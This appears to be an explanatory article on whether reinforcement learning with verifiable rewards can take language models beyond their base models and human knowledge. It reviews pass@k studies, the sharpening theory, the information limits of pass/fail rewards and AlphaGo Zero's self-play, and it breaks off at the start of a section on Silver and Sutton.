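# Can language models improve themselves past human data through reinforcement learning?

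## Reinforcement learning on language models and the supposed ceiling

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Since 2024 AI companies have used it to make language models much better at mathematics and programming. Some researchers think it draws out abilities the model had already picked up from human-written text, so the gains must eventually run out. Others think it can build new abilities and might take language models past what people know, as it took the program AlphaZero past human play in Go. The dispute still appeared to be open in October 2026, based on the survey of it in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026).

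### From predicting text to trial and error

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, the researcher Nathan Lambert explains that the model takes a run of tokens, which are chunks of words, and predicts the next one. Repeating this produces a whole answer. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, most of it written by people. The result is called a base model. In Understanding AI's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of thinking*, Lambert calls base models "mostly autocomplete models". They continue a text plausibly, but a plausible continuation may not answer a question. Everything developers do to the model after pretraining is called post-training.

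*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for the form of post-training discussed here. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored a model's answers with a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the second model with an automatic check, so it works only on tasks where such a check exists. There are many of these tasks, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct answers, passed tests, satisfied constraints, valid proofs and simulator scores among the usable signals.

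The best-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate human-written solutions. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems against the known answers, and a compiler ran its code against a set of tests. The model's average score on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

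One step of this training goes as follows. The model produces a group of rollouts, which are sampled attempts at the same question (DeepSeek-AI used 16). The check gives each rollout a reward, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The procedure then compares each reward with the rest of the group, using a formula that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as part of a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization:

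advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In a group of 8 rollouts with 2 successes, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. In proportion to these advantages, the update raises the probability of every token in the two successful rollouts and lowers it for every token in the other six. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rare successes count for more. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the training stable. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400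 such steps, each on 32 questions.

The model learns only from text it generates itself, without any worked solutions. The check judges each attempt as a whole and doesn't show which line of a long argument was good. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a weakness of the method on very hard questions, and on very easy ones, where every rollout succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 8 will contain no success 99.2% of the time, and a group of 16 will contain none 98.4% of the time. The worry about a ceiling starts with this lack of signal. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the problems that most require new ways of reasoning give the model nothing to learn from.

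### Counting attempts

Researchers compare models over many attempts as well as one to tell whether training has added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. In one of the paper's examples, a single attempt at a problem succeeded with probability 0.005, but at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 39% of the time.

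In practice they drew n samples per problem, more than k, counted the c correct ones, and worked out the chance that k samples picked at random from the n would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over problems

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of 200 samples is correct, the estimate of pass@100 for that problem is one half.

The ranking of two models can flip as k grows. Suppose a test has ten problems. A base model solves each of them on 10% of attempts. After reinforcement learning the model solves six of them on 90% of attempts and the other four never. (The figures are invented for the illustration.)

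| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants an answer on the first try, but it can no longer solve four problems that the base model could solve given enough attempts. Real models sometimes behave this way. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. Pass@k is less reliable at large k because lucky guesses start to count. This is a greater danger in mathematics, where often only the final number is checked, than in programming, where code has to pass a whole set of tests.

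### Support and the elicitation ceiling

A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Language models compute their probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so unless the sampling rules forbid some tokens, every finite text is in the support, including a correct proof of every theorem that has a short one. The claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model outside the support of its base model is therefore almost empty if taken literally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who make the best-known case for a ceiling in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that if k, the number of samples per problem, were astronomically large, even random tokens would produce the right reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular text of just 20 tokens would turn up on average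 once in 10^100 random tries.

Practical support, the part that shows up within a stated number of samples, is what matters, and Wu and colleagues make it measurable. If a model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, n attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. For a problem the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, that probability is about 10% with 1,024 attempts and 56% with 8,192. Practical support therefore depends on the number of samples, and a claim that a problem lies beyond a model is incomplete without that number.

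Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as training that makes reachable behaviour more likely, and creation as training that brings unreachable behaviour within reach. They also show why elicitation alone can produce large gains. Suppose training maximises reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its base. The ideal solution multiplies each output's old probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With a pass/fail reward, this multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). For β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, enough to raise a success rate of one in 10,000 to 69%. Someone who tested the model only once per problem before and after training would think it had learned something new.

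This formula does not by itself prove that there is a ceiling, because it describes the ideal optimum for a fixed reference model. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so in principle the factors from successive rounds multiply. Sampling sets a stricter limit, because a success that never occurs in any group of rollouts is never reinforced.

The elicitation ceiling is the best performance that anyone could get from a model using only what it learned in pretraining, and the ceiling claim is that reinforcement learning can approach this level but not pass it. Yue and colleagues write that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They use the base model's pass@256 to approximate the ceiling and measure how far the trained model's single-attempt score falls below it. The ceiling can be far above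 the model's single-attempt score. If training had made Codex solve on its first attempt every problem it could solve in a hundred attempts, its score would have more than doubled, even though it could solve no new problems.

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert compares post-training to a Formula 1 team's work during the season. He observes that a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then spends the season improving the aerodynamics, and that the best teams gain more this way than from one chassis to the next. His own example is a small open model, OLMoE, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 through changes in post-training while most of its pretraining stayed the same. He grants that post-training can also teach new skills, but it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and he thinks it is often safer to assume that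 the model was exposed to it in pretraining.

### Three things called self-improvement

This debate is hard to follow partly because "self-improvement" has many meanings. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the term used for everything from a model revising its own draft to systems that carry out AI research. The question of a ceiling requires separating three meanings.

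In the first, a model trains on its own outputs with no outside check. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) analyses this as sharpening, in which training shifts probability towards the responses the model rates most highly, such as those it is most certain of. This can help because the responses a model is more certain of are often better, and good answers may be easier for it to rate than to produce. But if the model is confidently wrong, the training won't correct it.

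In the second, a model trains on its own attempts, and an outside verifier checks which ones are right. RLVR is the standard case. The tasks may come from people, or the model may generate them itself in a form of self-play. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts this kind of training as self-improvement even with an outside verifier, provided the loop runs without continuing human supervision and each round builds on the last.

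The third is automated AI research, where AI systems do the work that produces the next model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a cycle in which AI speeds up AI research and the research yields better AI systems, which speed it up further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as agents that build and train their own successors.

The ceiling claim is directly about training in which something outside the model checks its answers. It applies at least as strongly to training without an outside check, where the model also judges its own answers. It does not directly limit automated AI research, because human or AI researchers can change the pretraining data, model design or training method, and so produce a different base model with a different ceiling.

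### The question and four answers

The question is whether reinforcement learning against an outside check, starting from a base model trained on human text, can keep bringing new problems within the model's practical support until it solves problems that nobody has solved. This involves two separate thresholds: surpassing the base model and surpassing human knowledge. A model might outgrow its base model and still fall short of a good mathematician. It might also produce something new to humanity while staying within its base model's reach, if the base model could already, on rare occasions, combine human ideas in a way no person had.

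Four views compete.

- Reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model: it moves probability towards good outputs that were already within reach, and stops paying when these run out.
- Self-play can leave human knowledge behind: given a reliable check and a supply of tasks that grow harder as the model improves, a language model can do what AlphaZero did in Go.
- The ceiling moves one step at a time: mastering problems just within reach makes the next ones reachable, and, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, training on solvable sub-tasks can build chains of reasoning absent from the base model.
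- AI-run research gets round the limits of any one model: even if each model has a ceiling, AI systems can help to build a successor whose ceiling is higher.

Whether reinforcement learning has a ceiling matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI progress so much that each advance brings the next one sooner. The idea dates to 1965, when I. J. Good proposed that sufficiently capable machines could help design better ones. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, this feedback happens across research as a whole and doesn't require any single program to rewrite its own code. If there is no ceiling, though, part of the feedback could happen within the training of one model. A company could turn computing power into ability wherever it had a good way to check the model's work, without waiting for new human data or a new base model.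 If there is a ceiling, reinforcement learning can improve each base model only so far, and an explosion would depend on building new base models, which is slower.

A ceiling would not rule out an explosion. Much depends on whether the ceiling lies above the skill needed to do AI research, and that may differ from one part of the job to another. Chen, Wang and Qu cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck. Code comes with tests that can reward a model within minutes, but nobody has an equally quick test for whether a research problem was worth choosing.

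## The view that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

On this view, a pretrained language model can already solve, at least occasionally, nearly every problem it will be able to solve after reinforcement learning. Once training has made those occasional successes routine, further progress requires a better base model or text from another source.

### Where the base model catches up

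People usually cite a study by Yue and colleagues, a group mostly at Tsinghua University, which won a best paper runner-up award at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They compared trained models with the base models they were trained from, over many attempts. For mathematics, they used the base models Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), along with versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024, an American competition. Each model made at least 128 attempts at every problem, and 1,024 at the problems from AIME and from AMC, another American competition.

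The trained models were ahead when given one attempt. With more attempts, the base models caught up, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two trained models with especially strong AIME scores began as much as 30% ahead of their base models and still fell behind. The pattern was the same in programming and visual mathematics, although the starting models in programming had already gone through other post-training.

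The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had also solved all but one of those.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run. These are the scores on 821 competition problems that the training did not use:

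| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The single-attempt score nearly tripled, while the score over 256 attempts fell by about five points. Most of that drop came late in training. When the same team compared six training algorithms on these problems, three scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at 256 attempts. So the evidence that reinforcement learning fails to expand the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that it shrinks that range.

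The table also shows that after 450 steps of training, performance was still over 40 points below the supposed ceiling. Even if that ceiling is real, better training methods could bring further gains for years.

To check how much lucky guesses had inflated the scores, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound argument for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, they found one for five of the base model's six, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of the trained model's six. Lucky guesses do occur, but they don't explain why the two models' curves cross. The curves also cross in programming, where guessing has little effect.

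They also argue that the trained model's lines of reasoning were already present in the base model, and they support this by measuring perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text. A low perplexity means that the model might well have produced the text itself. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own answers.

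The perplexity check is the weakest part of the case. It covered two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, which can hide the choices that matter. Suppose the base model gives one crucial token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a thousand, while the trained model is nearly certain of it. That token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only 0.7%.

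The contrast with distillation is stronger evidence. DeepSeek-AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning produced by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and this model solved clearly more problems than its base at every number of attempts. A model of that size evidently has room for the extra ability. Wu and colleagues compared the methods more closely by training the same base model on the same dataset twice, once by imitation of example solutions and once by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 55.2%. So the model could learn to solve more problems, but it needed to see solutions that its own attempts didn't supply.

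### Why training would stop there

The formula that Li and Liu use to explain large gains from elicitation also gives the simplest argument for a ceiling. For some question, let p(y) be the base model's probability for an answer y, q(y) the trained model's, and r(y) the reward. Training with a penalty for drift looks for the q that maximises

average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

Here KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of log(q(y)/p(y)). It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Now define a tilted version of the base model:

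q\*(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result turns the quantity to maximise into

β × log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q\*)

The term with Z does not depend on q, and the other term is never positive, so the best choice is q = q\*. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times some factor, so an answer that started with zero probability still has zero probability, however large its reward.

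With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a base success rate s becomes

s × e^(1/β) / (1 − s + s × e^(1/β))

At β = 0.1, training raises the success rate to about 0.96 on a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand tries, but only to about 0.00002 on one that it solves once in a billion.

The strength of this argument depends on β, which the experimenter chooses. Halving it to 0.05 raises the ideal solution's success rate on the one-in-a-billion problem to 33%. In their comparison of algorithms, Yue and colleagues removed the penalty, and the trained models still didn't get clearly ahead of the base model. When they restored a penalty with β = 0.001, the single-attempt score hardly changed and the score over 128 attempts got much worse. At that setting e^(1/β) has 435 digits, so the ideal solution would succeed almost certainly on any problem the base model had ever solved,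 which means the penalty can't be what limits these models.

Sampling is the better explanation for why reinforcement learning would only sharpen the base model. The ideal solution accounts for every possible answer, but actual training uses only the answers the model samples. At a success rate of 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success, and the rest provide no learning signal. But a lone success in such a group has an advantage of about +3.9, which produces a large update, and a few such updates may be enough to start learning.

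If a model solves a question only once in a billion attempts, reinforcement learning has practically no successes to reinforce. DeepSeek-AI's whole run produced about 5.3 million rollouts. If the model had started with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each question, the run would have produced about 5,300 successes even without any improvement. With a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected number is 0.005.

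*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the dead zone. (GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization.) On the hard problems it studied, a model with ordinary training still failed to solve about 65% within 16 attempts. The paper's remedy is to give the model the start of a known solution and let it finish, adjusting the length of the start so that the task is neither too hard nor too easy. This lets the model learn from many of the problems, but it requires somebody to have the solution already, which somewhat supports the ceiling view.

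Problems on which every rollout fails seem to matter in practice as well as in principle. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of such problems and the model's performance across training checkpoints. Some of that correlation is expected, since a weaker model fails every rollout on more problems.

A model could plausibly lose problems it could once solve because all problems share the same parameters. When all the rollouts on a problem fail, nothing in the training protects the model's ability to solve it from the side effects of updates that other problems cause. Yue and colleagues add that an answer unlike those the base model tends to give is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps pulling the model back towards its usual answers. They think this makes Go a poor guide to what reinforcement learning can do for language models. A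 Go program can start from random play because it has few choices at each move. There are so many possible texts that a language model needs pretraining to find any reward, but that pretraining also limits which answers it tries.

### Sharpening as a theory

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues worked out much of the mathematics for a model that has no outside check and must verify its own answers. They argue that such a model can improve because it can contain good answers that it has trouble producing. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that reprocessing what a model contains cannot add information to it.

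A language model can easily compute the probability of any given answer, but finding its most probable answer can be intractable because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Even the most probable answer may therefore hardly ever appear. The theory uses the logarithm of the base model's probability of an answer as the reward. A model counts as sharpened when, on nearly all prompts, it puts nearly all its probability on the base model's most probable answer.

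The simplest way to sharpen a model is to draw N answers to each prompt, keep the most probable one, and train the model to imitate it. With N = 50, this improved the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 19% on a set of competition problems and about 2% on GSM8K, compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Choosing answers by probability can also make results worse. With one OpenAI model on GSM8K, it favoured short answers that left out the reasoning the model needed.

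How hard sharpening is depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already puts on the best answer. The paper defines a coefficient

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(best answer)

If the best answer turns up once in 1,000 draws on every prompt, C is 1,000. The paper proves that any method that works by sampling from the base model and reading its probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to C. For long answers, C can be extremely large. This result is close to a theorem about the elicitation ceiling.

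The same paper contains a result that seems to avoid the ceiling. If reinforcement learning includes a bonus for exploring, then under the right assumptions the bound depends on how complicated the family of possible models is, instead of on C. In the paper's example, the logarithm of an answer's probability depends linearly on d known features, apart from the term that makes the probabilities sum to one. C can grow exponentially with d in this family, but with exploration the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. Because of the linear structure, scores on some answers give information about answers that haven't been sampled, so the algorithm doesn't have to find the best one by chance.

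The paper calls the example stylised, and the example also requires the best answer to beat the runner-up by a clear margin. A more basic limit is that the target is still the answer the base model rates highest, whether or not that answer is right. Exploration avoids the need for coverage and reaches that answer sooner.

When an outside verifier rewards correct answers, exploration could in principle do more than sharpen the base model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that a learner which explores well may need little feedback even without good coverage, but that coverage still sets a minimum running time for any algorithm that works with the model by sampling from it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward covers only the final outcome, any method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward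 checks to improve much on the base model. Real mathematics problems may not resemble these worst cases. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), a method that uses the model's internal representations to pick more varied answers made better use of the verifier than random sampling for most pairs of model and task. It is not yet known whether such exploration can take a model beyond sharpening.

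### A ceiling made of cost

The main objection to this argument is that a language model never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so the rule that zero stays zero never applies. The objection is correct, so the limit must come from how much computation it takes to sample very unlikely text.

The computation required can still be prohibitive. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a problem that the model solves once in a billion attempts needs about 10^13 tokens for each success, which is roughly Toby Ord's estimate of all the text OpenAI used to train GPT-4. But there is no fixed limit on how rare a success can be, since ten times the computing power brings within reach problems that the model solves a tenth as often.

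Wu and colleagues measured where the limit falls when models get as many attempts as a laboratory can practically run. They compared which questions a model could solve before and after training, usually with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. They mainly studied versions of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had unusually long reinforcement learning and whose developers say the training widened its abilities. The later version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model could. Both models solved another 2,388.

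Sharpening can look like a new skill, as it did on hard graph-colouring puzzles in the earlier version of ProRL. With one attempt per puzzle, the starting model solved 12% and the trained model 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved 100%.

ProRL started from a model into which DeepSeek-AI had already distilled reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, not from a base model, so some of the easy gains may have been made before reinforcement learning began. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts, so reinforcement learning does sometimes widen the range of problems a model can solve. In larger models the losses nearly disappear. One with 14 billion parameters gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that chance could easily produce, because a model may solve a question near the limit of its ability in one batch of attempts and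 miss it in the next. But 16 is also a small gain compared with the 2,474 questions the model could solve both before and after training.

Rare successes take so much compute partly because each rollout carries so little information. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares this with pretraining. A pass or fail gives at most one bit, which over a rollout of more than 10,000 tokens is less than 0.0001 bits per token. In pretraining the model predicts every token, and Ord estimates that this yields about 3 bits per token for most of the process. The gap is wider on tasks that take a million tokens. Across the whole range of task lengths, he estimates that RL yields between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

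One bit is the best case, which requires a success rate of one half. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, sets out how the yield falls on harder problems. For a success rate p, the average information in a pass/fail result is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If a model has a probability p = 0.001 of solving a problem, it gets about 0.011 bits on average from learning whether its attempt was correct. Seeing the correct answer instead gives it −log₂(p), or about 10 bits. When p is one in a billion, the figures are 0.00000003 bits and 30 bits. As problems get harder, a model gains more from seeing a solution and less from having its own attempt marked. This fits the contrast between distillation and reinforcement learning, and Patel thinks it explains why reinforcement learning seems only to elicit abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

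These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. As Oxford AIGI acknowledges, knowing whether a solution works is nearly always useful, while much pretraining text is of little use. Partial credit could also give the model more information per rollout. Ord doesn't conclude that there is a limit to how good a model can become at any one task. He points out that reinforcement learning took programs far past human level in Go, and guesses that, because it is inefficient, models will improve on the tasks their developers train for and not much elsewhere.

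Ord's other estimate bears more directly on cost. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to calculate that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more when it answers. He argues that the early gains were cheap because companies had spent so little on this kind of training before. If he is right, reinforcement learning could become uneconomic long before it reached any limit set by the base model.

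### What the trained model adds

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, it should be possible to get the same improvement by sharpening the base model without training. Siyu Zhang, Yuquan Lu and colleagues tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model solved 10.0% with one attempt and the trained model solved 19.3%. They measured how much of that gain various changes to the base model could recover.

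Power sampling sharpens the model's distribution directly, by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescaling. An answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Doing this exactly is infeasible for long texts, so the researchers approximated it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer. The method recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on easier competition problems, depending on the model, but it did not consistently outperform greedy decoding on AIME.

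A different intervention raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval, 77% to 109%). The base model wrote the answer, except where its top choice for the next token differed from the trained model's. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the researchers used the trained model's choice.

Four percent of an average answer is still about 250 tokens, and each one changes what the base model writes next. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The later tokens added more, but they were hard to imitate. When the researchers kept the opening and used the base model's top choice at the later points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. Rules that inserted "Wait", a word the trained model often used before checking its work, cut the base model's score by more than half.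 In the successful answers the researchers examined closely, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, so it remains unclear which replacements mattered.

This rules out one meaning of "only sharpening". If reinforcement learning only pushed a model towards the outputs it already gave the highest probability, power sampling and the base model's top choices should have done much better on AIME. The sampler left 22% of its AIME answers unfinished, against 12% for ordinary sampling, so a better sampler might narrow the gap. But the gap was also large on the easier problems, where the sampler did help, for all three pairs of models the researchers tested.

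The experiment is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning sharpens the base model towards answers that a verifier marks as correct. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model catches up in this way. The base model could already produce correct answers, but it lacked a good way to choose between continuations, and its own probabilities were a poor guide on hard problems. The verifier supplied that information, and training stored it in a small share of the model's decisions. Saying that reinforcement learning "only" sharpens the base model is misleading if it implies that the base model could already identify the right answers.

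The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. A system can apparently have the trained model's good decisions without its loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show reinforcement learning creating reasoning that the base model couldn't produce, since the mixture is a different system from either model.

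A few well-placed tokens may also help during training, by producing successes that a model's own rollouts lack. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MINTRL*, had a second model review rollouts as they were written and replace mistaken steps with short corrections, at most four per rollout and 64 tokens each. Their analysis shows that if the right token always has at least a 1% chance under the model in training, three corrections can reach solutions a million times rarer than its usual ones. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tests, and moderate intervention worked better than heavy. The corrections came from a model with more training or from the same model with extra information, so a defender of the ceiling can fairly count them as outside help.

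## The view that self-play can leave human knowledge behind

In 2017 the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten one of the world's best players. Some researchers conclude that AI systems could go beyond human knowledge in other fields in the same way, if they have a reliable check on their work and tasks that get harder as they improve.

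### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned first from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. It beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor that learned only from games against itself.

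AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a board position, it produces a probability p for each possible move and a number v, between −1 and +1, that estimates how likely the current player is to win. Its parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move the program looks ahead with a tree search made up of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At every position along the way it picks the move a with the highest value of

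Q(a) + c × p(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Here N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried move a, and "total visits" is the sum of these counts over all available moves. Q(a) is the average of the network's estimates v for the positions those simulations reached, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

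In an invented example, the network gives move A a probability of 90% and move B 10%, and c is 1. The first 41 simulations all try A, with an average result of 0.5. A now scores 0.5 + 0.9 × √41/42 ≈ 0.637, and B scores 0.1 × √41 ≈ 0.640, so the next simulation tries B. If the positions after B look good, Q(B) rises and the search tries B more often. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, the search gives it a probability of 75%, compared with the network's 10%.

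The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The result z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a. The first part is smallest when v predicts the result correctly, and the second when the network's probabilities match those of the search. In the example, training pushes the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%. The next search starts from these better guesses and improves on them again.

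In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and the 100–0 match followed after 72 hours. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts, and it predicted 60.4% of them correctly on one test. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. AlphaGo Zero remained worse at predicting expert moves, which suggests it had learned to play differently from human experts. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It was slow to understand ladders, a pattern of captures that human players learn in their first lessons.

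### What the search adds

A second, larger version trained for 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it against earlier programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Learned from human games | Searches while playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | No | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
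| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5,185 |

Even after 40 days of training, search added 2,130 points to the network's rating. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. The network therefore always had a much stronger player to learn from, and that player got stronger whenever the network did.

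RLVR in its plain form has no such step, so a model can learn only from the best answers it happens to produce. AlphaGo Zero's search usually finds better moves than the network would choose, even in games that the player goes on to lose. Search also provides far more feedback than RLVR, which gives one pass or fail for a whole rollout. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run trained on 1.4 billion sampled positions, about 290 for each game played, and each position came with a full set of search probabilities.

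A long chain of reasoning can do some of what search does, since a model can try an approach and go back when it is failing. This may be part of why reasoning models improve as much as they do. But plain RLVR doesn't train the model to give immediately the answers it now reaches only after long reasoning. AlphaGo Zero's training does the equivalent for Go, because at every position it trains the network to predict the result of the search without running it.

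In December 2017, AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, it was stronger than the other programs in all three games, and slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero at Go. It also examined far fewer positions than conventional programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading chess program, examined 70 million.

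A program could beat people just by making fewer mistakes, without having any knowledge they lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for new knowledge directly. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and showed positions illustrating them to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving such positions. The sample is small, and Schut and colleagues say only that AlphaZero "may" hold knowledge beyond what people already had, but the result suggests that self-play produced ideas that strong players could recognise and use.

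### The argument from Go to everything else

David Silver, who was head of reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who helped to found the field, make the general case. The argument of Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, runs roughly as follows:

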